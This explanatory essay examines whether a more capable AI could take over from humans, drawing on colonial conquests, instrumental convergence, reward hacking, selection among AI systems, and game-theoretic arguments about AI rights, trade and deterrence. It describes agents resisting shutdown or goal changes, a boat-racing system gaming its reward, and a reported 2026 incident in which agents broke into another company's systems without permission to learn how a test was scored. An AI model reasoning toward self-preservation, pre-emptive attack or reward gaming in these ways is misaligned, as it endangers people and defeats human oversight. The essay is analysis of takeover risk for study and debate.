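Here h is the model's horizon and t is the length of the task. A model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at 79% of 7-hour tasks, but at fewer than 3% of projects that take a person 1,000 hours, or half a working year. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach 1,000 hours in about 19 months. Failure would also matter more in taking over a country than in most software tasks, because a failed attempt would alert everyone and there might be no second one.

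### Three conquests

Small groups have sometimes gained control of much larger societies. AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discussed three examples in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). He argued that these conquerors had only somewhat better technology and cunning than their opponents, so an AI system might not need a huge advantage to take control either.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later after a long siege. Tens of thousands of Mesoamericans served with the Spaniards as warriors, guides and translators, according to an article from Oxford University Press (2021). Spaniards made up less than 1% of the attackers at the siege, according to another Oxford University Press article. Many of the city's enemies had resented Aztec rule for years. The historian Matthew Restall counts the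 idea that a few hundred Spaniards defeated an empire among his *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. He argues that native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards played a secondary part.

Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 with a Spanish force sent to arrest Cortés. In *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (1995), the demographer Robert McCaa concluded that the outbreak killed less than half the population, but a much larger share than smallpox killed in Europe. The historian Francis Brooks had argued that it was mild. Adults and children fell ill at the same time, so there was often nobody to bring them food or water. The dead included Cuitlahuac, the Aztec ruler whose forces had driven the Spaniards out of the city that June. But smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, among them Maxixcatzin, the lord who had persuaded the Tlaxcalans to stay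 loyal to him. Cortés gained politically because he chose successors to many of the dead rulers.

Weapons mattered too, though historians disagree about which mattered most. Restall thinks that steel swords did more than guns or horses. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review in Times Higher Education, objects that he underrates mounted lancers, against whom the Aztecs and Incas had no effective defence.

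Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just won a civil war against his brother. Pizarro invited him to a meeting, attacked his attendants and took him hostage, then used him to give orders to the rest of the empire. Historians have often blamed smallpox for killing the previous emperor, Huayna Capac, whose death led to the civil war. *Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2013) questions both that diagnosis and smallpox's role in the collapse of Peru's population. The conquest continued for decades after Atahualpa's capture. Inca rebels destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, and the last Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

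Afonso de Albuquerque tried to control trade in the Indian Ocean for Portugal by seizing its main ports. He took Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. He had no help from disease, according to the Imperial & Global Forum's review of Roger Crowley's *Conquerors* (2016). Some of his opponents had more cannon than he did. But he failed to take Aden, so he never closed the Red Sea to his rivals, and he did not try to conquer the great empires inland.

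| | Cortés in Mexico | Pizarro in Peru | Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Steel, horses and some guns, all new to the Aztecs | The same, also new to the Incas | Better ships, but opponents had cannon too |
| Disease | Smallpox killed rulers on both sides | Disputed | No help |
| Local allies | Nearly all of his army | Inca factions and subject peoples | Important, especially in local conflicts |
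| Experience | Earlier Spanish conquests in the Caribbean | Those, and Cortés's example | Decades of Portuguese forts and raids in Africa |

Kokotajlo thinks experience is the missing part of the explanation. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. Pizarro knew what had happened when Cortés took a ruler hostage, while Atahualpa had no reason to expect the same tactic. A commenter replied that disease explained the conquests in the Americas better, since Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos. He withdrew the concession after reading three long books on the subject.

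The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* that, contrary to the usual story, Europeans had no general military superiority before the Industrial Revolution. The Portuguese dominated the sea largely because the great Asian powers cared much more about land. His *Myths of military revolution* attributes European expansion mostly to local support and, above all, to Europeans' deference to states too strong to attack.

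The three conquests also leave out expeditions that failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico in 1520, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528. They had steel, horses, European diseases and decades of Spanish experience, but they found no empire to take over and made no lasting alliances. Only four of them reached Mexico, eight years later.

Local allies therefore seem to have mattered most in Mexico, where a few hundred outsiders could not have won without them. The people of Mexico as a whole were more powerful than Cortés and could have killed every Spaniard in the country, so the conquests are poor evidence that a small group can defeat a united society. They do show that a society may not unite in time. Tlaxcala's leaders had sensible reasons to join Cortés against an old enemy, but their descendants lived under Spanish rule for three centuries. Kokotajlo draws a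 similar lesson about AI, and suggests imagining a war between people with AI advisers and people without them that ends with the advisers in charge.

### Ownership, weapons and authority

Some advantages have little to do with ability. Whoever owns the computers, for example, can decide which AI systems run on them. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho warns in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) that human-level AI could radically concentrate the economy and break democratic institutions. If that happened, the owners of AI, rather than AI itself, might control the future, as long as the systems kept obeying them.

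Control of weapons does not require intelligence either. Sotala notes that anyone with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war without being unusually clever. An AI system could gain control of weapons simply because an army found it useful. Cold Takes describes a future in which people put AI systems in charge of drones and military aircraft. Those systems would already control military forces at the start of any conflict.

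Legal authority works only while other people accept it. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI used its legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 90% of the staff threatened to resign, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. The essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses the episode to suggest that removing an AI system could become too disruptive, even if those in charge had concluded that it was dangerous. Altman had the support of most of the staff, which an AI system might lack. But a company that could no longer operate without the system would have much the same reason to back down.

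Software can also gain authority because people assume it is right. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, mostly of theft, fraud or false accounting, largely because an accounting program called Horizon showed that money was missing. Horizon was faulty, but English courts presumed that computers worked properly unless someone showed otherwise, and the accused rarely had access to the evidence they needed to do so. Horizon had no intelligence or goals, but people still gave its figures more weight than the word of hundreds of the accused.

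### Power that people hand over

An AI system might not have to compete for any of these advantages. Sotala lists several reasons people might deliberately release an AI from their control. They might want to make money or keep up with competitors, or they might be criminals or terrorists. They might also think the AI deserves freedom, trust it completely, or be desperate enough to accept the risk, for example because they are dying.

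Competition is probably the most important of these reasons because it penalises firms that stop to check their AI's decisions, so it affects even people who would rather be careful. Sotala (2016) points out in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that the incentive to give AI control grows as AI does more of the economy's work. Each firm can reasonably say that its own decision makes little difference.

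Human approval of an AI's advice may become a formality. Sotala imagines a company whose AI only gives advice. The advice has never been wrong, so no manager wants to risk their job by rejecting it. The managers still officially make every decision, but in practice the AI has come to make them, with no clear moment when this changed.

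## What would set a more powerful entity against human interests

Even an entity that ran every army and factory on Earth would threaten people only if it pursued goals, if those goals conflicted with human interests or took no account of them, and if people couldn't correct the outcome afterwards.

A more powerful entity would threaten human interests only if people also failed to correct it, a condition that is easy to overlook. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped wipe nearly a trillion dollars off the value of US shares within minutes. Most prices recovered within the hour, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. This was possible because people still ran the exchanges and the trading programs had no goal that would have led them to resist.

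### Why different goals lead to the same means

People who worry about superintelligence rarely claim to know what it would want. They rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of an agent that wants only to calculate digits of pi. The argument then goes as follows:

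1. The agent will calculate more digits if it keeps running, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off.
2. It will keep calculating only if it still wants digits, so it has a reason to stop people from changing its goal.
3. Better reasoning and better technology would speed up the work, so it has a reason to improve both.
4. More computers and energy would also help, so it has a reason to acquire them.
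5. People might switch it off or change its goal, and they use resources that it could use, so it has a reason to get them out of the way.

Most of these steps would help an agent whether its goal was to make paperclips or cure malaria. The agent wouldn't need a survival instinct or a dislike of people to take them. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were off.

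The argument assumes that great intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. Bostrom defends this as the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a mind general enough to threaten humanity would be able to reflect on its goals and would give up absurd or immoral ones. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without giving up such goals.

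Bostrom allows for many exceptions. An agent that can copy itself may not care whether a particular copy survives, as long as something continues to pursue its goal. An agent might also change its goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. Greater intelligence isn't always worth the resources it takes. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. An agent with equally powerful rivals may also have few resources left to take.

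### From useful to catastrophic

People don't pursue everything that would help them reach their goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that writers on AI often fail to distinguish three claims: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. The usual arguments support the first claim much better than the third.

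Suppose a delivery robot has a 90% chance of completing its delivery if people can switch it off, and a 99% chance if it disables the switch. If its only goal is to complete the delivery, it gains an expected 0.09 of a delivery by disabling the switch. But if it also counts disobeying people as a loss of 0.1 of a delivery, it will leave the switch alone.

This restraint depends on the size of the goal. If the robot wants to make a million deliveries and has the same chances with each, disabling the switch gains it 90,000 deliveries, and a penalty of 0.1 is too small to deter it. Thorstad calls this kind of problem "rapid swamping". An agent can care about people and still sacrifice them if it values something else that it can always get more of.

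Other philosophers have tried to predict what an agent would do without knowing its goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, supposes that the agent's desires are picked at random. He finds that it would tend to protect those desires and prefer choices that leave less to chance, but he doesn't think it follows that it would seek power in general. Tarsney is more sympathetic to the power-seeking thesis, and thinks it predicts most about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is the case that matters most here.

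We can learn little about actual AI systems from these results, because nobody picks their goals at random. As Bales and colleagues point out, the important question is whether power would be useful for the goals that AI systems end up with. Those goals depend on what developers intend and how they train the systems.

### Broad and narrow goals

Bales thinks much depends on whether an AI system's goals are broadly or narrowly scoped. His example is a system that trades stocks. A broadly scoped goal would be to make money, where more is always better, with no restrictions on when or how. A narrowly scoped goal would be to advise, within the next minute, on whether to make one particular trade.

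The system with the narrow goal has little use for a country's electricity supply and no reason to influence what happens after the minute is over. The system with the broad goal would always benefit from more computing power, influence over regulators and protection from interference. It might try to remove even a small risk of being shut down, and might get so much work out of people, or take so many of their resources, that they could no longer build good lives.

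A goal that sounds narrow can still have broad effects. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it might keep recounting them and gather more resources to check its count, because each check makes success slightly more certain. Bales therefore treats a goal as narrow only if the agent ignores tiny improvements in its chance of success. He adds that many systems with modest goals could together do what one ambitious system would, just as a swarm of locusts can strip a field although each insect eats little.

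Bales ends with ten claims on which the case for radical disempowerment depends. Four are about goals:

- Some AI systems will be driven by goals.
- Some of those goals will be broadly scoped.
- People won't have enough control over the goals to make them compatible with human flourishing.
- The goals will give the systems reason to seek power.

Three are about whether the systems would get it:

- Some systems with goals will be much more capable than humans at the relevant tasks.
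- Such systems will outnumber humans.
- People will voluntarily hand them a lot of power.

The last three are about the circumstances:

- At some stage, AI systems will be strong enough to overpower people but will still benefit from human labour or have reason to fear human opposition.
- Force will work better than peaceful cooperation for getting that labour and preventing that opposition.
- AI systems will seek power in ways that take it from others.

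These claims don't all have to be true for people to be in danger. For example, an AI that wanted every resource on Earth could ruin people's lives without needing their labour or fearing them. So it would be a mistake to estimate the risk by multiplying ten probabilities together. Bales accepts that the case for disempowerment is fairly strong if the most extreme assumptions hold, but considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative. Any claim that catastrophe is the default outcome needs better support than those arguments give.

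### How people treat animals

Human behaviour towards animals is the best available evidence of how a much more powerful species treats weaker ones. It shows three causes of harm.

One possible cause is hostility. In the early twentieth century, the US government hired hunters to exterminate wolves because they were killing livestock. By mid-century, hardly any wolves were left in the country outside Alaska and northern Minnesota.

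People have harmed far more animals by using them. They kill over 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens. Breeders have made meat chickens grow so fast that a typical one in 2005 weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks old as one of a 1957 breed on the same feed. Many have trouble walking. Chickens are now by far the most numerous birds in the world, so a species can become very numerous under human control while its members live badly.

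People harm wild land animals mostly through indifference, as with the gorillas' forest. Farming alone takes up almost half of the world's habitable land. Yudkowsky had this kind of harm in mind when he wrote that an AI might neither love nor hate people but have another use for their atoms. An AI could harm people this way long before it had a use for their atoms, for example by covering farmland with solar panels.

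Other evidence is more encouraging. Dogs outnumber wolves by more than a thousand to one because people like them and find them useful. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* gives bees as another example of a species that benefits from living alongside a far more powerful one. People also protect animals that are no use to them. After spending decades killing wolves, the US government brought some from Canada in 1995 and released them in Yellowstone National Park.

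Even gorillas have benefited from human protection. The mountain gorilla population in the Virunga mountains of central Africa fell to about 250 by the early 1980s but rose to 604 by 2016. Martha Robbins and colleagues reported in 2011 that gorillas with daily guards and access to vets had increased by about 4% a year, while groups with only ordinary protection had slowly declined. The recovery therefore took much deliberate effort. People made that effort partly out of goodwill and partly for money, since tourists in Rwanda pay as much as $1,500 each to spend an hour with the gorillas.

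Greater power doesn't determine how a species will treat weaker ones. People have exterminated wolves and later brought them back to the same country because they wanted different things, even though the wolves had become no stronger. But human kindness to animals seems to draw on feelings that evolved for looking after children and companions, and it is strongest towards animals that resemble them. An AI might not have similar feelings.

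An AI that cared about people even slightly might let them live, because it might give up very little by doing so. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, and that keeping the Earth habitable might slow its growth by something more like a month than a year. But a conflict can kill people whom the winner would have been content to leave alone, and the same commenter puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%.

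### People build AI

Gorillas had no influence over what humans became, but people choose what AI systems to build, what to train them to do and whether to release them. Companies also have a reason to choose carefully, since one that caused a catastrophe would go out of business. People's influence over AI is the most important difference between the two cases, and they would have had none over the goals of aliens.

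Bales and colleagues accept the point but doubt that it is enough, because developers don't write an AI system's goals into it directly. They often train it by reinforcement learning, which can go wrong in two ways.

The reward used to train an AI system may not match what its developers want. In a boat-racing game that gave points along the way, one system learned to steer in circles because this earned more points than finishing the race.

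Even with a suitable reward, a system may learn a goal that matches the reward only during training. For example, one system learned to collect apples and avoid monsters in a virtual world where shields protected it. When researchers moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields.

Thorstad replies that such examples mostly involve very simple systems. Language models understand what people mean, so they are less likely to take an instruction absurdly literally. Russell imagined a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave everyone tumours so that it could test more drugs. When Thorstad proposed this plan to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, it refused and explained why the plan would be wrong. He also points out that some misalignment is harmless, such as a system slightly overvaluing green tea.

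The reply shows that the model, unlike the boat-racing system, knew what people wanted. It is weaker evidence of what a model would do when working towards a result over many steps. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were general-purpose systems far more capable than GPT-4o. They were almost certainly intelligent enough to see that nobody had asked them to attack another company.

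That incident is some of the clearest evidence from 2026 about unwanted goals in current systems. Just to learn how a test was scored, the agents sought access to computers and worked together without permission, roughly as instrumental convergence predicts. But METR's findings don't show that they wanted lasting power or wished anyone harm. Their aim looks more like the boat's pursuit of points than a plan to rule the world, and OpenAI was still able to correct the problem.

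An AI may not need very human motives to be safe. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests that systems with strange motives might still be reliable enough for practical use, even in situations unlike their training. But the paper also says it is extremely dangerous to rely on such a system to turn down power over humans once it is smarter than they are. People can test a boat-racing program again after it fails, but they may not get a second attempt with a system that can prevent correction.

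### Whether competition would make AI selfish

Humans inherited their appetite for status and territory from ancestors who competed to survive and reproduce. AI systems have no such ancestors, so some researchers see no reason to expect them to want to dominate anyone. Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition could give them similar traits anyway.

Natural selection can occur without DNA, as long as individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems meet all of these conditions, since companies build many different models, base new ones on old ones and copy those that sell. Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whatever its intentions. For example, male lions that kill other males' cubs leave more offspring, even though they don't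 understand inheritance.

If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI has more options, so it will tend to make more money, and other companies will copy it. Similarly, a system that is awkward to remove will last longer than one that people can easily switch off. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* applies the same reasoning to two countries run by AI. If one devotes itself to its citizens' comfort and the other to growth, the second will eventually become powerful enough to take over the first.

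Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that selection among AI systems is closer to breeding than to natural selection. Dogs also varied, reproduced and competed, but people decided which ones had puppies and often chose the docile ones. AI developers have even more control, because they can redesign a system from scratch or borrow a good idea from a competitor's. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI would be very dangerous if it went "feral" and began reproducing without human supervision.

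Which side is right depends on how strong the two kinds of selection are. Suppose 1% of AI systems are ruthless, and that they spread 10% faster than the others with each generation. The ratio of ruthless to scrupulous systems after n generations would be:

(1/99) × 1.1ⁿ

Ruthless systems would become the majority after 49 generations. If inspectors removed 10% of them each generation, the growth factor would be 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, and they would slowly die out. But if the systems became better at hiding and the inspectors caught only 5%, the factor would be about 1.05, and the ruthless systems would spread again.

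Selective breeding works only if breeders can see the trait they want and are free to select for it. A dog that bites is easy to identify, but an AI that tells its users what they want to hear may look more helpful than an honest one, and Hendrycks notes that training can reward this behavior. AI companies also compete with one another, so a company may know a safer system exists and still choose the more profitable one.

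In a paper discussed in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish AI that people breed from AI that evolves in an open environment outside human control. They warn that evolving AI might become dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence. Viruses and antibiotic-resistant bacteria have already evolved around people's defences without being intelligent.

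### Whether descendants are any different

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the prospect of successors with different values is a special reason to fear AI. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he argues that human culture is very flexible and has changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy. He expects all three to change more than fifty times faster within the next century or so. If he is right, future humans will be more powerful than people alive today and will have very different values, even if nobody builds advanced AI. They might also come into conflict with older generations who are still alive.

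Hanson's Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) goes further and describes AI systems as literal descendants. He argues that most of what shapes human behaviour now comes from culture rather than DNA, and that people are passing their culture on to AI, including humour, friendship, law and markets. He compares people who fear AI to someone who would ban leaving Earth because people in space might one day outnumber those who stayed.

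In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from training AI to fit into a human economy to expecting it to have human-like values. An AI could fit in without having those values, as an actor can play a loving parent without being one. Hanson also expects law and social pressure to restrain AI as they restrain people, but Carlsmith asks whether they would still work if AI systems held most of the hard power.

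Carlsmith finds the argument about future humans harder to dismiss. If their values would horrify even someone who fully understood them, that seems to be a reason to influence those values, not to stop worrying about AI. The descendants' being glad that nobody interfered wouldn't show that their values were good, since beings who loved suffering would be glad too. But Carlsmith is also uneasy about one generation trying to control the values of all later ones. Aristotle defended slavery, and if he had been able to make his view permanent, he might have prevented a change he would have welcomed had he understood the case for it.

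Hanson's objection is a good one against anyone who thinks the future must keep today's values, but it does less to answer the fear that AI will kill or impoverish people who are already alive. Human children depend on their parents for years and usually become attached to them. However strange their opinions, they also need air, water and food, which gives them their own reasons to keep the planet habitable. An AI could inherit every book people have written and still have none of these needs.

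## Whether trade, law or fear of retaliation would protect humans

Even an entity that cared nothing for people might trade with them rather than fight them if it gained more that way. People already depend on such arrangements. Bakers can sell bread to customers they don't care about, and countries that dislike each other can trade for decades. It is less clear whether such arrangements would last if one side became far stronger than the other.

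### Why the weaker side can gain from trade

The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Whether they can gain depends on their opportunity costs, meaning how much of one good each party has to give up to produce another. A party has a comparative advantage in whatever it can produce at a lower opportunity cost than the other party.

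Suppose an AI system with a fleet of robots can make 20 batteries or do 40 repairs in a day, while a human village can make 2 batteries or do 20 repairs. The AI is better at both. But the AI gives up half a battery for each repair it does, while the village gives up only a tenth of a battery, so the village has a comparative advantage in repairs.

Without trade, each side spends half the day on each job. With trade, the village does only repairs, while the AI spends three-quarters of the day on batteries and the rest on repairs. The village does 10 repairs for the AI in exchange for 2 batteries.

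| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 10 batteries, 20 repairs | 13 batteries, 20 repairs |
| Village | 1 battery, 10 repairs | 2 batteries, 10 repairs |

Both sides end up with more batteries and as many repairs as before, without working longer. Any exchange rate between 2 and 10 repairs per battery would leave both better off.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use an everyday example to show how a more capable party can still gain from trade. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of work. She does better paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. An AI system can copy itself, so it wouldn't run short of time as the lawyer does, but it could run short of chips. If it wanted only to discover prime numbers, it might prefer to hire people to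 look after its servers and use all its chips to find primes. Greater intelligence would not by itself remove this reason to trade, because the better the AI became at finding primes, the more it would lose by doing anything else.

### What comparative advantage does not guarantee

The weaker side does better with trade than without it, but it may not earn enough to live on. Nobody will pay a person more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work:

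highest hourly wage = hourly cost of the machine / hours of human work it does in an hour

If a machine costs $2 an hour and does ten hours of human work in that time, a person doing the same work can earn at most 20 cents an hour. If chips are so scarce that the machine costs $500 an hour, the wage could reach $50. Wages for work that AI can do therefore depend on how scarce the machines are, and the rapid fall in the price of AI performance suggests they will be low.

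Trade may also fail to protect humans if a superintelligence can get what they offer more easily elsewhere. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so a superintelligence that had spread through the solar system would give up very little by leaving people their share. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault would still say no. He wouldn't accept a biscuit in exchange either, even if he valued it at more than $77, because he could buy one for much less in a shop.

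Farm horses needed land to feed them. In 1915, the United States had more than 25 million horses and mules, which ate the crops from more than a fifth of its harvested cropland. By 1960, after farmers had bought millions of tractors, about 3 million were left. Horses still had a comparative advantage at some jobs, since a tractor pulling a milk cart couldn't plough at the same time. But if a horse did $100 of work a year and ate the crops from land that could have earned $150, its owner lost $50 by keeping it. The economist Wassily Leontief warned in 1983 that machines could displace human workers as tractors had displaced horses.

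Unlike horses, people can own things. Someone whose labour is worthless can still live on rent or on shares in AI companies, as long as everyone else respects their property. But billions of people own very little. The number of horses in the US has since risen to over six million, but mostly because people enjoy riding them, so the recovery doesn't suggest that humans could survive by being useful.

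People need land too, and the world has only about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Solar panels on that much land could generate roughly 20 kilowatts on average, enough to run more than a dozen H100 chips and their cooling. Salib and Goldstein accept that this kind of competition could be fatal. An AI short of chips could gain by hiring people, who don't need chips to live, but an AI short of energy would have reason to "seize global power production for itself and let humans starve in the dark." They hope that a very capable AI would solve its energy problem, perhaps with fusion reactors. But an AI short of chips would presumably make more, and would then need more power to run them.

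Ricardo's argument also compares trade only with no trade, not with theft. In the village example, the AI ends up with 13 batteries and 20 repairs if it trades. If it could force the villagers to spend the whole day on repairs for nothing, it would have 20 batteries and 20 repairs. Trade is the better choice for the AI only if forcing the villagers to work would use up more than 7 batteries a day.

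### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Grace (2023) replies that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as clearing pipes, cleaning the outsides of tall buildings and keeping other insects off crops. She estimates that a million ants would eat about $3 of sugar a day and might clean a small cafeteria's floor for $5, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

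Grace thinks the real obstacle to trading with ants is communication. Nobody can tell ants what to do or promise to pay them, and ants may lack the memory to keep their side of a bargain. If people could tell the ants in a kitchen that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving, both sides would gain. AI systems can already talk to people, so they wouldn't face this obstacle.

Grace is right that a weak creature can still be useful. But communication also makes it easier to force someone to work. Slave owners used language to command and threaten the people they enslaved. Grace also concedes that humans may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to humans. Ants can do things that people can't, while AI may come to do everything that people can. She expects humans to keep some niche uses for a while, but those uses might support only a few people.

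### Giving AI systems contracts and property

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, want to change the law so that AI systems gain more from trade than from force. Under current law, an AI system is property, and its owner can delete or retrain it at any time. The owner has good reason to do so if the system pursues goals of its own. An AI that expects this has a reason to attack first, and the threat of punishment can't deter it because it already expects to be deleted or retrained.

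Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game in which each side can ignore the other or try to disempower it permanently. The exact payoffs are arbitrary, but their order matters.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI therefore does better by attacking in either case, and so do humans. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

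A contract not to attack wouldn't solve the problem, since the victims of a successful attack would have no court left to turn to. According to Salib and Goldstein, a simple right not to be deleted wouldn't solve it either. Humans would lose by granting that right and get little in return, so an AI would expect them to take it back. Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. An AI could then, for example, design a vaccine in exchange for computing time and rely on a court to enforce the deal.

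In their model, each such deal is worth 3 to each side, and the deals continue until one side attacks. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

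The result is more fragile than it looks. The model gives distant gains the same weight as immediate ones, and Salib and Goldstein write that changing this would generally just mean that more deals were necessary. But suppose there is a probability x that trade will end after each deal. The expected value of trading is then:

3 / x

Trade is worth more than 5,000 only if x is below 0.06%. If x is 0.1%, trade is worth 3,000, and a surprise attack is worth more. A rapidly improving AI has a particular reason to expect trade to end, because it may foresee no longer needing anything from people.

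Mistrust could also cause a war that neither side wants. Even if trade is the best outcome for both, each side should attack if it is confident enough that the other is about to. Depending on how much long-term trade is worth to them, it may be enough to think that an attack is more likely than not. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this problem, and argue that giving AIs rights would help by showing that humans intend to cooperate.

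An AI with an income could spend it on chips, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would increase the danger if a moderately powerful AI used them to become so powerful that it no longer feared people or gained from trading with them. They would withdraw the rights from any AI that built up its ability to harm people, and would not give AI systems a right to copy or improve themselves. These limits are sensible, but they would be hardest to enforce against the most capable systems. AI companies are also improving their systems as fast as they can, so a moderately powerful AI might soon become more powerful even without rights.

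Companies may not want to build AI systems that have rights, because a company that has spent billions of dollars training a system will want to own what the system earns. Episode 44 of the podcast AXRP (2025), an interview with Salib, covers whether companies could build such systems profitably.

### The Goldilocks zone

An AI that needs human labour or fears human resistance has a reason to bargain with people, but also a reason to subdue them. Bales uses the term "Goldilocks zone" for the range of abilities in which an AI could subdue people and would want to. An AI below this range is too weak, and one above it has little reason to subdue people because its own machines do every job better and people can't threaten it.

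If AI improves gradually, it should pass through the zone at some point. But Bales acknowledges that the zone may not exist, because any system able to subdue humanity might already be too capable to need or fear it. The uneven abilities of current AI make the zone more plausible, since a system could be very good at hacking and persuasion while still relying on people to repair power lines.

Force might not be the best option even within the zone. Bales points out that countries can often get what they want from each other through trade, with less risk and expense than war. But he also cites research suggesting that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while trade with many partners can make it more likely, because each country then depends less on any one of the others. An AI that could trade with many other AI systems would likewise lose less by fighting humans.

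People would not necessarily be safe from an AI above the zone. Bales notes that an AI whose goals require a lot of resources might still take the land and energy people depend on. Humans clear gorillas' forests even though they don't need gorillas' labour or fear their anger.

### Retaliation and allies

A weaker side can also protect itself by making victory expensive. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20% of all resources, with each side having a 50% chance of winning the rest. Each side can then expect to end up with this share of the original total:

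chance of winning × share of resources that survives = 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%

Each side should prefer any peaceful division that gives it more than 40%. But if the AI's chance of winning rises to 95%, the AI can expect 76% from a war and humans only 4%. The two sides could still make peace, but humans might have to accept little more than 4%. If the AI could also win without destroying anything, it would expect 95% and humans 5%, and no peaceful division would leave both sides better off than war.

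The threat of retaliation deters an attack only if people could still do great damage afterwards. Nuclear-armed submarines give some countries this ability against each other. Against an AI, people could threaten data centres and power stations, and Salib and Goldstein mention a possible system that would automatically destroy valuable resources if AI took over. Bales thinks that sufficiently destructive weapons might lead even a selfish AI to leave the Earth to humans and take the rest of the galaxy.

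These threats have serious weaknesses. An AI might not believe that people would destroy the power stations they depend on themselves. It might also choose a weapon that leaves nobody able to retaliate, such as a disease, which would kill people without damaging computers. An automatic system could go off by mistake. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false, which may have prevented a war.

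*A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* assumes that a rational AI will attempt a takeover only if it sees a realistic chance of success, and that its estimate of that chance is reasonably accurate. An overconfident AI could attack with little chance of winning and do enormous harm before it lost. Deterrence also requires the AI to have something to lose, and an AI that expected to be deleted would have very little. This is the best reason to take Salib and Goldstein's proposal seriously despite the problems with their model.

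Bales notes that humans under attack could use the AI systems they still controlled, which would reduce the attacker's advantage even if those systems were less capable. Humans might also find allies among independent AI systems, as long as they still owned enough chips and power stations to have something to offer. Such an alliance might not last, because the AI systems might need humans less after winning, just as the Spanish needed their Tlaxcalan allies much less once they ruled Mexico.

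### Dependence on people

In 2026, AI systems can't keep operating without people to run power stations, mine metals and replace broken parts. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts. An AI that killed everyone would probably lose its electricity within days and could not replace its chips as they failed.

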